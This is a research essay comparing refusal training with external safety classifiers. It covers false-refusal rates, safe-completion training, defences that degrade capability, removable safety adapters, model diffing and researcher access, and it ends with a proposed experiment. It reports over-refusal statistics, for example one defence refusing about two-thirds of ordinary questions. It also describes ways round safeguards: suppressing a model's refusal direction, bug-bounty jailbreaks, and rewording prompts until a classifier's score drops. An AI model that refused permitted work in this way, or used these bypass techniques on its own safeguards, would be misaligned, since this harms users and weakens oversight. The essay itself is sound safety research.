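Sharma and colleagues measured false refusals on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. Classifiers that covered only chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.17 points. When the researchers used the same method with the broader rules from their bug bounty, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

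The 2026 production system also covers all four kinds of weapon, and it flagged 0.05% of queries over a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but that older figure counts conversations, not queries. Compared with the 0.073% in the first row of the table, the drop is 32%, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system did. The probe's main contribution was to reduce the compute the system needs. Some of the flagged queries were presumably harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be a little below 0.05%.

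An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in false refusals on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did. A classifier might therefore block a chemist every week, even if it never blocks someone who uses Claude to plan holidays.

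These systems were designed to block a small set of weapons questions and allow other scientific ones. For Fable 5, Anthropic decided that a narrow block might no longer be enough, partly because well-resourced attackers could use the model for risky biological research that looks much like ordinary research. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its classifiers sent most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

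It is tempting to set this 5% beside the 0.05% and conclude that the broad classifiers fire a hundred times as often. But one is a rate per session and the other a rate per query. If a classifier flags each query independently with probability p, the chance that it fires at least once in a session of n queries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

That chance is 4.9% with p = 0.05% and sessions of 100 queries, and also with p = 0.5% and sessions of 10 queries. The same session rate can therefore come from per-query rates that differ by a factor of ten.

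Flags aren't independent, which makes converting between per-session and per-query rates even less reliable. A biologist may trigger the classifier with every message, while most programmers never trigger it. If every query in 5% of sessions were flagged, and all sessions were equally long, the per-query rate would also be 5%. Fable 5's classifiers almost certainly fire more often than the narrow ones because they cover so much more, but we can't tell how much more often from the published figures.

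When the narrow system raises a false alarm, the user also gets no answer at all, while a Fable 5 user still gets one from the model that was Anthropic's best public model until that launch. That probably made it easier for Anthropic to accept so many false alarms.

### Training for safe answers instead of refusals

The number of false refusals from trained-in safety depends heavily on the training method, as the XSTest results showed earlier. These refusals happen partly because refusal training makes the model judge the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3 model. The model gave a full answer when asked in dry technical language how to ignite a material used in fireworks, but refused when a request for the same information was worded more suspiciously.

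Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between answering directly, giving general guidance without the dangerous details, and declining with an explanation and some safer suggestions. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response with

r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer scores h = 1 and s = 0. Its reward is 0. A curt refusal with h = 0.1 and s = 1 earns 0.1, and a general explanation with h = 0.6 and s = 1 earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can. Helpfulness here includes pointing the user to a good alternative, so a well-explained refusal can also score highly.

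OpenAI trained two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, changing only the safety training. Outside reviewers compared their answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from real ChatGPT traffic. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%, with ties in the rest. But automatic graders found the safe-completion model slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit activity. Yuan and colleagues think this difference consisted mostly of less serious failures.

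This is good evidence that blunt refusals are a form of safety training with unnecessarily large downsides. The experiment didn't measure the downsides of safety training as a whole, because it had no comparison without safety training.

Safe completions make a model harder to study because researchers can no longer sort its answers neatly into refusals and compliance. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 sensitive questions fully, gives general guidance on another 40 and declines 20. Its refusal rate is 20% or 60%, depending on whether the partial answers count as refusals. Graders can also mistake a deliberately incomplete answer for ignorance, so testers who discard the refusals and score the rest may underestimate what the model knows, with no visible sign of the error.

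In one published comparison, readers can compare the rates of full refusal but not those of partial refusal. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, had a language model sort answers into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. For one model and defence, they report 40.2% full refusals and 70.9% partial ones, which add up to more than 100%, so the partial figure must include at least some of the full refusals. For another model and defence, they report 67.7% full refusals and 0.8% partial ones, so there the partial figure can't include all the full refusals.

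### Does the model lose ability?

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues set out mainly to measure how defences affect a model's other abilities. They tested eleven defences on six fairly small open models, measuring safety, false refusals, accuracy and token use. The results for Mistral-7B illustrate how differently the defences behave. LlamaGuard is a separate classifier that checks the answer. The perplexity filter rejects prompts whose wording is statistically unusual, and Self-Defend has the model examine the request before answering.

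| Defence on Mistral-7B | Unsafe prompts answered | Ordinary questions fully refused | School maths accuracy | Health question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 55% | 42% |
| LlamaGuard | 25.5% | 2.0% | 55% | 14% |
| Perplexity filter | 27.5% | 43.3% | 55% | 42% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 1% | 10% |

Self-Defend nearly eliminated unsafe answers from one model but made it almost useless for anything else. The damage varied by model, and Llama-3.1-8B still scored 81% on school maths with the same defence.

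The perplexity filter did not affect accuracy in maths or health, but it rejected more than two in five ordinary questions and barely improved safety. Zhang and colleagues still recommend such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they need little computation and preserve benchmark scores. Their own refusal figures are a strong argument against that advice, and a developer who looked only at capability benchmarks would miss these refusals.

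LlamaGuard is the closest of the eleven to the external classifiers discussed here, and its result is puzzling. A filter on answers can't make a model worse at medicine, so the fall from 42% to 14% should mean that it blocked about two-thirds of the correct answers. But it caused no extra refusals on ordinary questions. It may have flagged medical content specifically, or there may have been a scoring error. There is no way to tell without a count of blocked answers.

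Latency and energy use varied just as much. SmoothLLM, which queries the model repeatedly with altered prompts, raised both by more than 400% on the Llama model.

All eleven defences operate while the model is running and none retrains it to refuse, so the study can't show how much refusal training reduces a model's abilities. Indirect evidence comes from Arditi and colleagues, who suppressed the refusal direction and found that scores on a broad knowledge exam barely changed. If refusal had been keeping the model from using much of its general knowledge, those scores should have risen. But suppressing one direction doesn't undo the training, which may have changed the weights in other ways.

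Google reports a mild benefit from a related kind of training, which uses examples of hedging and refusal to reduce invented answers. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* says that adding these examples improved factual accuracy without harming other results. The refusals concern things the model doesn't know rather than things it shouldn't say, and the report gives no separate figures for them. The re-use study lists side effects on performance among the risks of training safety into the main model, but doesn't measure them.

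A classifier leaves the ability in the weights but blocks some users from using it. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold for its own protein designers. At launch, a biologist using Fable 5 would usually have received help from the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to give selected biologists access to Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. It could do that by changing the settings around the model, whereas a developer whose model had learned to refuse biology questions would have to train and maintain a second model for the same customers.

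### The cost to research

If a model is trained to refuse, its developer has to build a helpful-only variant for capability tests. The developer then has to find out whether the variant still resembles the model it plans to release, and even Anthropic's extensive checks on its Mythos 5 variant left some doubt.

A developer that uses classifiers still has to make a helpful-only variant. Sharma and colleagues needed one for the classifiers' training examples and for the reference answers they used to grade attacks. A developer that trained no refusals into its model could use the deployed weights for both, but nobody in the cases described so far has done that.

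Classifiers mainly require extra testing rather than extra models. The developer has to test the model with the classifiers off, to learn what it can do, and with them on, to learn what users can get from it. A developer that also trains refusals into the model has three versions to test, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Developers usually use both safeguards, which makes the most work for research.

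Paying people to attack the system is a large part of the expense. Sharma and colleagues paid $95,000 in their first bug bounty for what they estimate was about 4,700 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour. Cunningham and colleagues argue that developers need to repeat such exercises regularly, because a system tuned only on synthetic tests can learn to pass those tests and still fail against people. Trained-in refusals need the same kind of attack testing.

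Probes take little compute to develop as well as to run. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving stored activations took far longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed the activations during training and tried several probes at once.

Classifiers have a clearer advantage when safeguards need updating. When a developer retrains a text classifier, it has to repeat the tests of the model and classifier together, but everything it has learned about the model alone still holds. Another round of refusal training changes the model's weights, so the developer has to repeat the capability tests, decide whether the old helpful-only variant is still similar enough to use in place of the new model, and reset the threshold of any probe that uses the model's activations. Researchers who have mapped a circuit in the old weights also have to check whether it is still there.

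## Can a deployed system keep its safeguards and still leave a clean model to study?

Developers could repeat less of their testing if they put the safety behaviour in a detachable part. They could also keep a copy of the model from before refusal training, or let more people examine the model with its safeguards off.

### Safety behaviour in a removable part

Krishna and colleagues' Disentangled Safety Adapters are small networks that run beside a frozen model. An adapter reads the model's activations without changing them, so the model's computation is the same as it would be without the adapter.

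Some of the adapters are classifiers. The most elaborate is a smaller copy of the model it guards, with 25 million parameters, connected to every layer of the original. Krishna and colleagues attached it to Qwen2.5 7B and compared its AUC, the ranking measure from Duan's tests, with that of three other detectors.

| Detector | Added computation | Hate speech | Unsafe prompts | Unsafe answers | Invented content |
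|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, 25M | under 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Linear probe | under 1% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Adapter, 25M | under 1% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Separate classifier, 7B | 100% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The adapter did about as well as a separate classifier the size of the guarded model, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Krishna and colleagues warn that they may not have found the best training for the large classifier. That classifier still did at least as well as the linear probe on every test, which suggests that much of the probe's advantage over small classifiers comes from the size of the model it reads, rather than from information about harm in the model's activations that no text classifier could find.

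A second type of adapter changes the answer. It produces its own logits for the next token, and the system mixes them with the model's:

p = softmax[λ · z_model + (1 − λ) · z_adapter].

Suppose the only candidates are "Sure" and "Sorry". The model's logit for "Sure" is 2 higher than its logit for "Sorry", while the adapter's logit for "Sorry" is 4 higher than its logit for "Sure". With λ = 1, the adapter has no influence and "Sure" has an 88% probability. With λ = 0.5, the combined logit difference is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 4 = −1, so the probability drops to 27%. With λ = 0, it is 2%. The developer can change λ at any time without retraining.

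Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training. In their best system, one adapter checked the prompt, and a second affected the answer only if the first flagged the prompt. This system cut Zephyr's score for harmful answers on StrongREJECT by 93% and kept 98% of its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and instruction following. Ordinary safety fine-tuning cut the StrongREJECT score by the same amount but kept only 90% of the MT-Bench score.

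The 93% figure may overstate how much the adapter improved safety. On flagged prompts the system used λ = 0, so the adapter wrote those answers by itself, and its writing got worse quickly once λ fell below 0.4. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to unhelpful answers, so some of the improvement could come from bad writing. A different adapter, which retrains a copy of the model's last two layers, cut the harmfulness score by 83% with no discernible loss on MT-Bench.

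A researcher who sets λ = 1 gets the original model back exactly. She can also compare the two sets of logits at each token to see what the adapter changed. But the model's activations depend on the text the system has already written. If the adapter makes the first word "Sorry", the model's later activations will reflect continuing an apology, so studying the model without the adapter's influence requires a separate run. The original model also keeps the effects of its own training. The Qwen model in the classifier tests, for example, was already instruction-tuned and may well refuse some requests itself.

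An attacker who has the weights can set λ = 1 too, so this design suits models that stay on the developer's servers. The main risk there is that the detector misses a harmful prompt and the unprotected model answers it.

Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, proposed a simpler switch. They trained a separable change to Mistral-7B's weights, ΔW, that the system would apply only when a detector flags a prompt. With the change always on, unsafe answers to a test set of harmful prompts fell from 50% to 3%, but the model did worse on a general knowledge exam. Their detector, a small network that reads the activations at the prompt's last token, flagged 87% of the harmful prompts and 1% of the exam questions.

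They report no result for the detector and the switch working together. If the prompts that the detector misses are typical, the rate of unsafe answers should be about

0.87 × 3% + 0.13 × 50% = 9.1%.

That is three times the rate with the change always on, but nearly all harmless prompts go to the unmodified model. Exam questions are also an easy test of false alarms, because they look nothing like attacks.

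The method also gives researchers two models to compare that differ by exactly the weight change ΔW. They can apply a fraction α of that change, using the weights W + αΔW, and study how the model's internal workings change as α increases. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that safety rose and exam scores fell gradually as α increased.

### Comparing a model before and after

Developers can get a similar pair by saving checkpoints (copies of the weights) before and after refusal training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses two open model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, because checkpoints are available for every stage of their post-training. Closed APIs offer no base model for comparison.

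Such checkpoints can help show when in training a refusal appeared. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared checkpoints of a small OLMo 2 model and found a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning but not in the base model. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) traces Tülu 3's refusals of questions about particular cultures to a later stage, preference optimisation. The model would answer a question about one country but refuse the same question about another. When the researchers copied activations from the answered version into the refused one, the model answered in 42 of 48 cases.

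These stages differ in their data and objectives, so the comparisons don't isolate refusal training. Yuan and colleagues used a more closely matched pair to test safe completions, though both models had safety training. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares three instruction-tuned models with refusal-tuned versions of themselves. It tests whether refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety share a direction, but not whether refusal training obscures everything else.

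Once researchers have two checkpoints, they can use model diffing, which compares the models' internals to find what training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used a tool called a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of concepts, or latents, for both models. Leaving out constants, it approximates their activations on a text x as

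h_base(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^base and h_chat(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j^chat.

The two models share f_j(x), which is how active latent j is, but each has its own vector d_j for that latent. If that vector has length zero in the base model but not in the chat model, the latent's concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

A latent can look chat-only even when the base model has the same concept. The original training method penalises long vectors, so it can shrink the base model's vector for that concept to zero. It can also represent one concept with different latents in the two models. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 latents the original method labelled chat-only were not specific to the chat model. They largely fixed this by keeping only the most active latents during training instead of penalising vector length.

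The improved crosscoder found several latents related to refusal, with different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions. Another responds to a user who says they dislike French people, but not to a question about building a bomb. So chat training seems to give refusal more internal structure than a single direction can describe.

To test whether the latents mattered, the researchers also added chat-only latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. Near the start of the answer, the half of the latents most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%.

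This comparison covers all of chat training, and 40% of the chat-only latents respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. The method also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the model has started to use differently. That distinction matters a lot for the legibility argument, since refusal training might only change how the model uses concepts it already had.

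Researchers can also compare unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a mechanism for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text, which they could turn on and off. This approach doesn't require a checkpoint from before refusal training, but the two models differ in many ways besides refusal training.

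Diffing tools still need checking against simpler methods. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports that having a language model compare two models' answers can work about as well as examining the models' internals. In some tests, both approaches found side effects of fine-tuning rather than the behaviour the training was meant to produce. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes earlier diffing methods as too resource-intensive or poor at explaining complex fine-tuning. Refusal training is complex because it is mixed with everything else an assistant learns.

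Publishing a checkpoint from before refusal training gives everyone a model that hasn't learned to refuse. If the refusing version is already public, this adds fairly little risk, because people can already remove its refusals easily. For a closed frontier model, it would add much more risk, because the classifiers would no longer apply and the developer couldn't take the weights back. The developer could instead compare the two checkpoints internally and publish the results, though outsiders would have to trust its choice of what to measure.

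### Who can study a model with its safeguards lifted?

A developer can give outsiders access without publishing the model's weights, by lifting safeguards for selected people on its own servers, logging what they do and cutting them off if necessary. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this, but mainly for people who want to use the models' dangerous abilities for defence or medicine.

At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced plans for cyber defenders and selected biologists but named no track for alignment or interpretability research. Governments can limit access too. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the US government had approved, and was still seeking access for other partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security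 researchers and to government and corporate partners.

Separate programmes for alignment researchers mostly offer funding or API credits, with little special access to models. Under the terms in Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), which predate Fable 5, successful applicants usually get $1,000 in API credits for standard models. They don't get nonpublic models, and even red-teamers have to follow the ordinary usage policy. Close collaborators of Anthropic employees can apply for an exemption, and a very limited number of testing partners can use nonpublic models before release. Anthropic also funds four-month safety research fellowships, but says fellows mainly use outside resources such as open models and public APIs.

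*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a family of fully open models whose release process comes closer to what these researchers need. The developers suppress the refusal direction in each release candidate and give outside evaluators access to the modified model. Testing only the version that refuses would understate the risk, since users can remove its refusals.

An interpretability researcher needs to record and change activations, so turning off the cyber classifiers on an ordinary API wouldn't help her much. A developer could instead let her run approved experiments on its servers and send her only the measurements, so the weights never leave. She might still extract dangerous answers, but the developer would have a record and could end her access. For a frontier model, this seems much better than publishing the weights.

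Everyone else would benefit from better records, starting with the classifier version and score, which Fable 5's documented API responses omit. An attacker would learn very little from a version number. Scores are riskier because an attacker could keep rewording a prompt until the score fell, so a developer might share them only with vetted researchers or publish them after retiring the classifier. Developers should also disclose any safeguard that changes the model's computation, which Anthropic initially failed to do clearly in the case Goldman reported.

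### The missing experiment

None of this shows whether refusal training makes the rest of a model harder to understand. An experiment could test that by building four systems from the same base model: one with refusal training, one with a classifier, one with both, and one with neither.

Researchers would first train the base model on documents containing 200 invented facts, half about an imaginary town and half about an imaginary chemical that the developers will later declare forbidden. The researchers would also train in a few habits, such as recommending a made-up brand. Because these facts and habits are all harmless, they could publish every checkpoint.

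They would then make two copies and give both the same instruction tuning. One would also learn to refuse questions about the chemical, while the other would get an equal number of harmless examples of similar length. The copies have to start from identical weights. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that six versions of a model looked alike after supervised fine-tuning but refused at different rates after the same preference training. Researchers should also repeat the whole procedure with at least five random seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.

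The same text classifier would guard both copies. A probe would have to be fitted to each model separately, which would give the two systems different classifiers. Researchers would then make four kinds of measurement.

To compare the two safeguards fairly, researchers would match their false refusal rates. The refusing model has no threshold to adjust, so they would measure it first, on 10,000 harmless prompts. If it refuses 2%, give or take about 0.3 points, they would set the classifier on the non-refusing model to block 2% as well. Separate teams could then attack the two systems. A system with both safeguards would refuse more harmless prompts, about 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4% if the two make independent mistakes. Because the model alone already refuses 2%, no threshold can bring the combined rate down to 2% without switching the classifier off, so researchers should report the higher rate alongside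 that system's results.

To compare capabilities, researchers would give both bare models ordinary tests in maths, science and coding, plus a quiz on the planted facts. If the refusal-trained model scored lower on the ordinary tests, that would suggest that refusal training had damaged it or made it perform below its ability.

**Accuracy of interpretability tools.** Teams who haven't seen the planted facts would get the weights, the same tools and the same amount of time. If there are 200 planted facts and a team reports 120 facts, 90 of them real, it has found 45% of the planted facts and 75% of its claims are right. Both numbers matter because a method that finds more of the real differences can also raise more false alarms, as Jiralerspong and Bricken's usually did when they tested it on artificial data with known answers. The teams should also examine a copy of the refusing model with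 its refusal direction suppressed.

Several outside teams with only API access would estimate what each of the four systems knows, how often it shows the planted habits, and which component stopped each of 100 requests. Researchers would compare the teams' answers with each other and with the correct answers, because the teams could all mistake a model's refusals for ignorance. Each team would do this twice, on different sets of prompts, once with records of which component acted and once without.

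| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| Tools recover clearly more facts about both subjects from the model without refusal training | Classifiers in place of refusal training |
| Tools recover more facts only about the chemical | Classifiers for that subject, refusal training for others |
| Suppressing the refusal direction recovers the missing facts | Refusal training, with a suppressed copy for research |
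| Tools recover the same facts, and outside testers judge the refusing model more accurately than the guarded one | Refusal training |
| Outside testers judge the guarded model more accurately, but only with component records | Classifiers, if the developer publishes those records |

Before starting, the researchers should decide how large a difference counts as "clearly more", and that threshold should exceed the variation between seeds. A result favoring classifiers would also count for less if attacks succeeded more often against the guarded model without refusals than against the refusing model.

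An imaginary chemical may not trigger whatever the model learned about real harm in pretraining. A second version of the experiment with questions about real weapons would address that, but its checkpoints would have to stay private. The effect of refusal training could also depend on model size. Tülu 3's 8B and 70B models share a training recipe, so researchers could run the experiment on both and compare the results.
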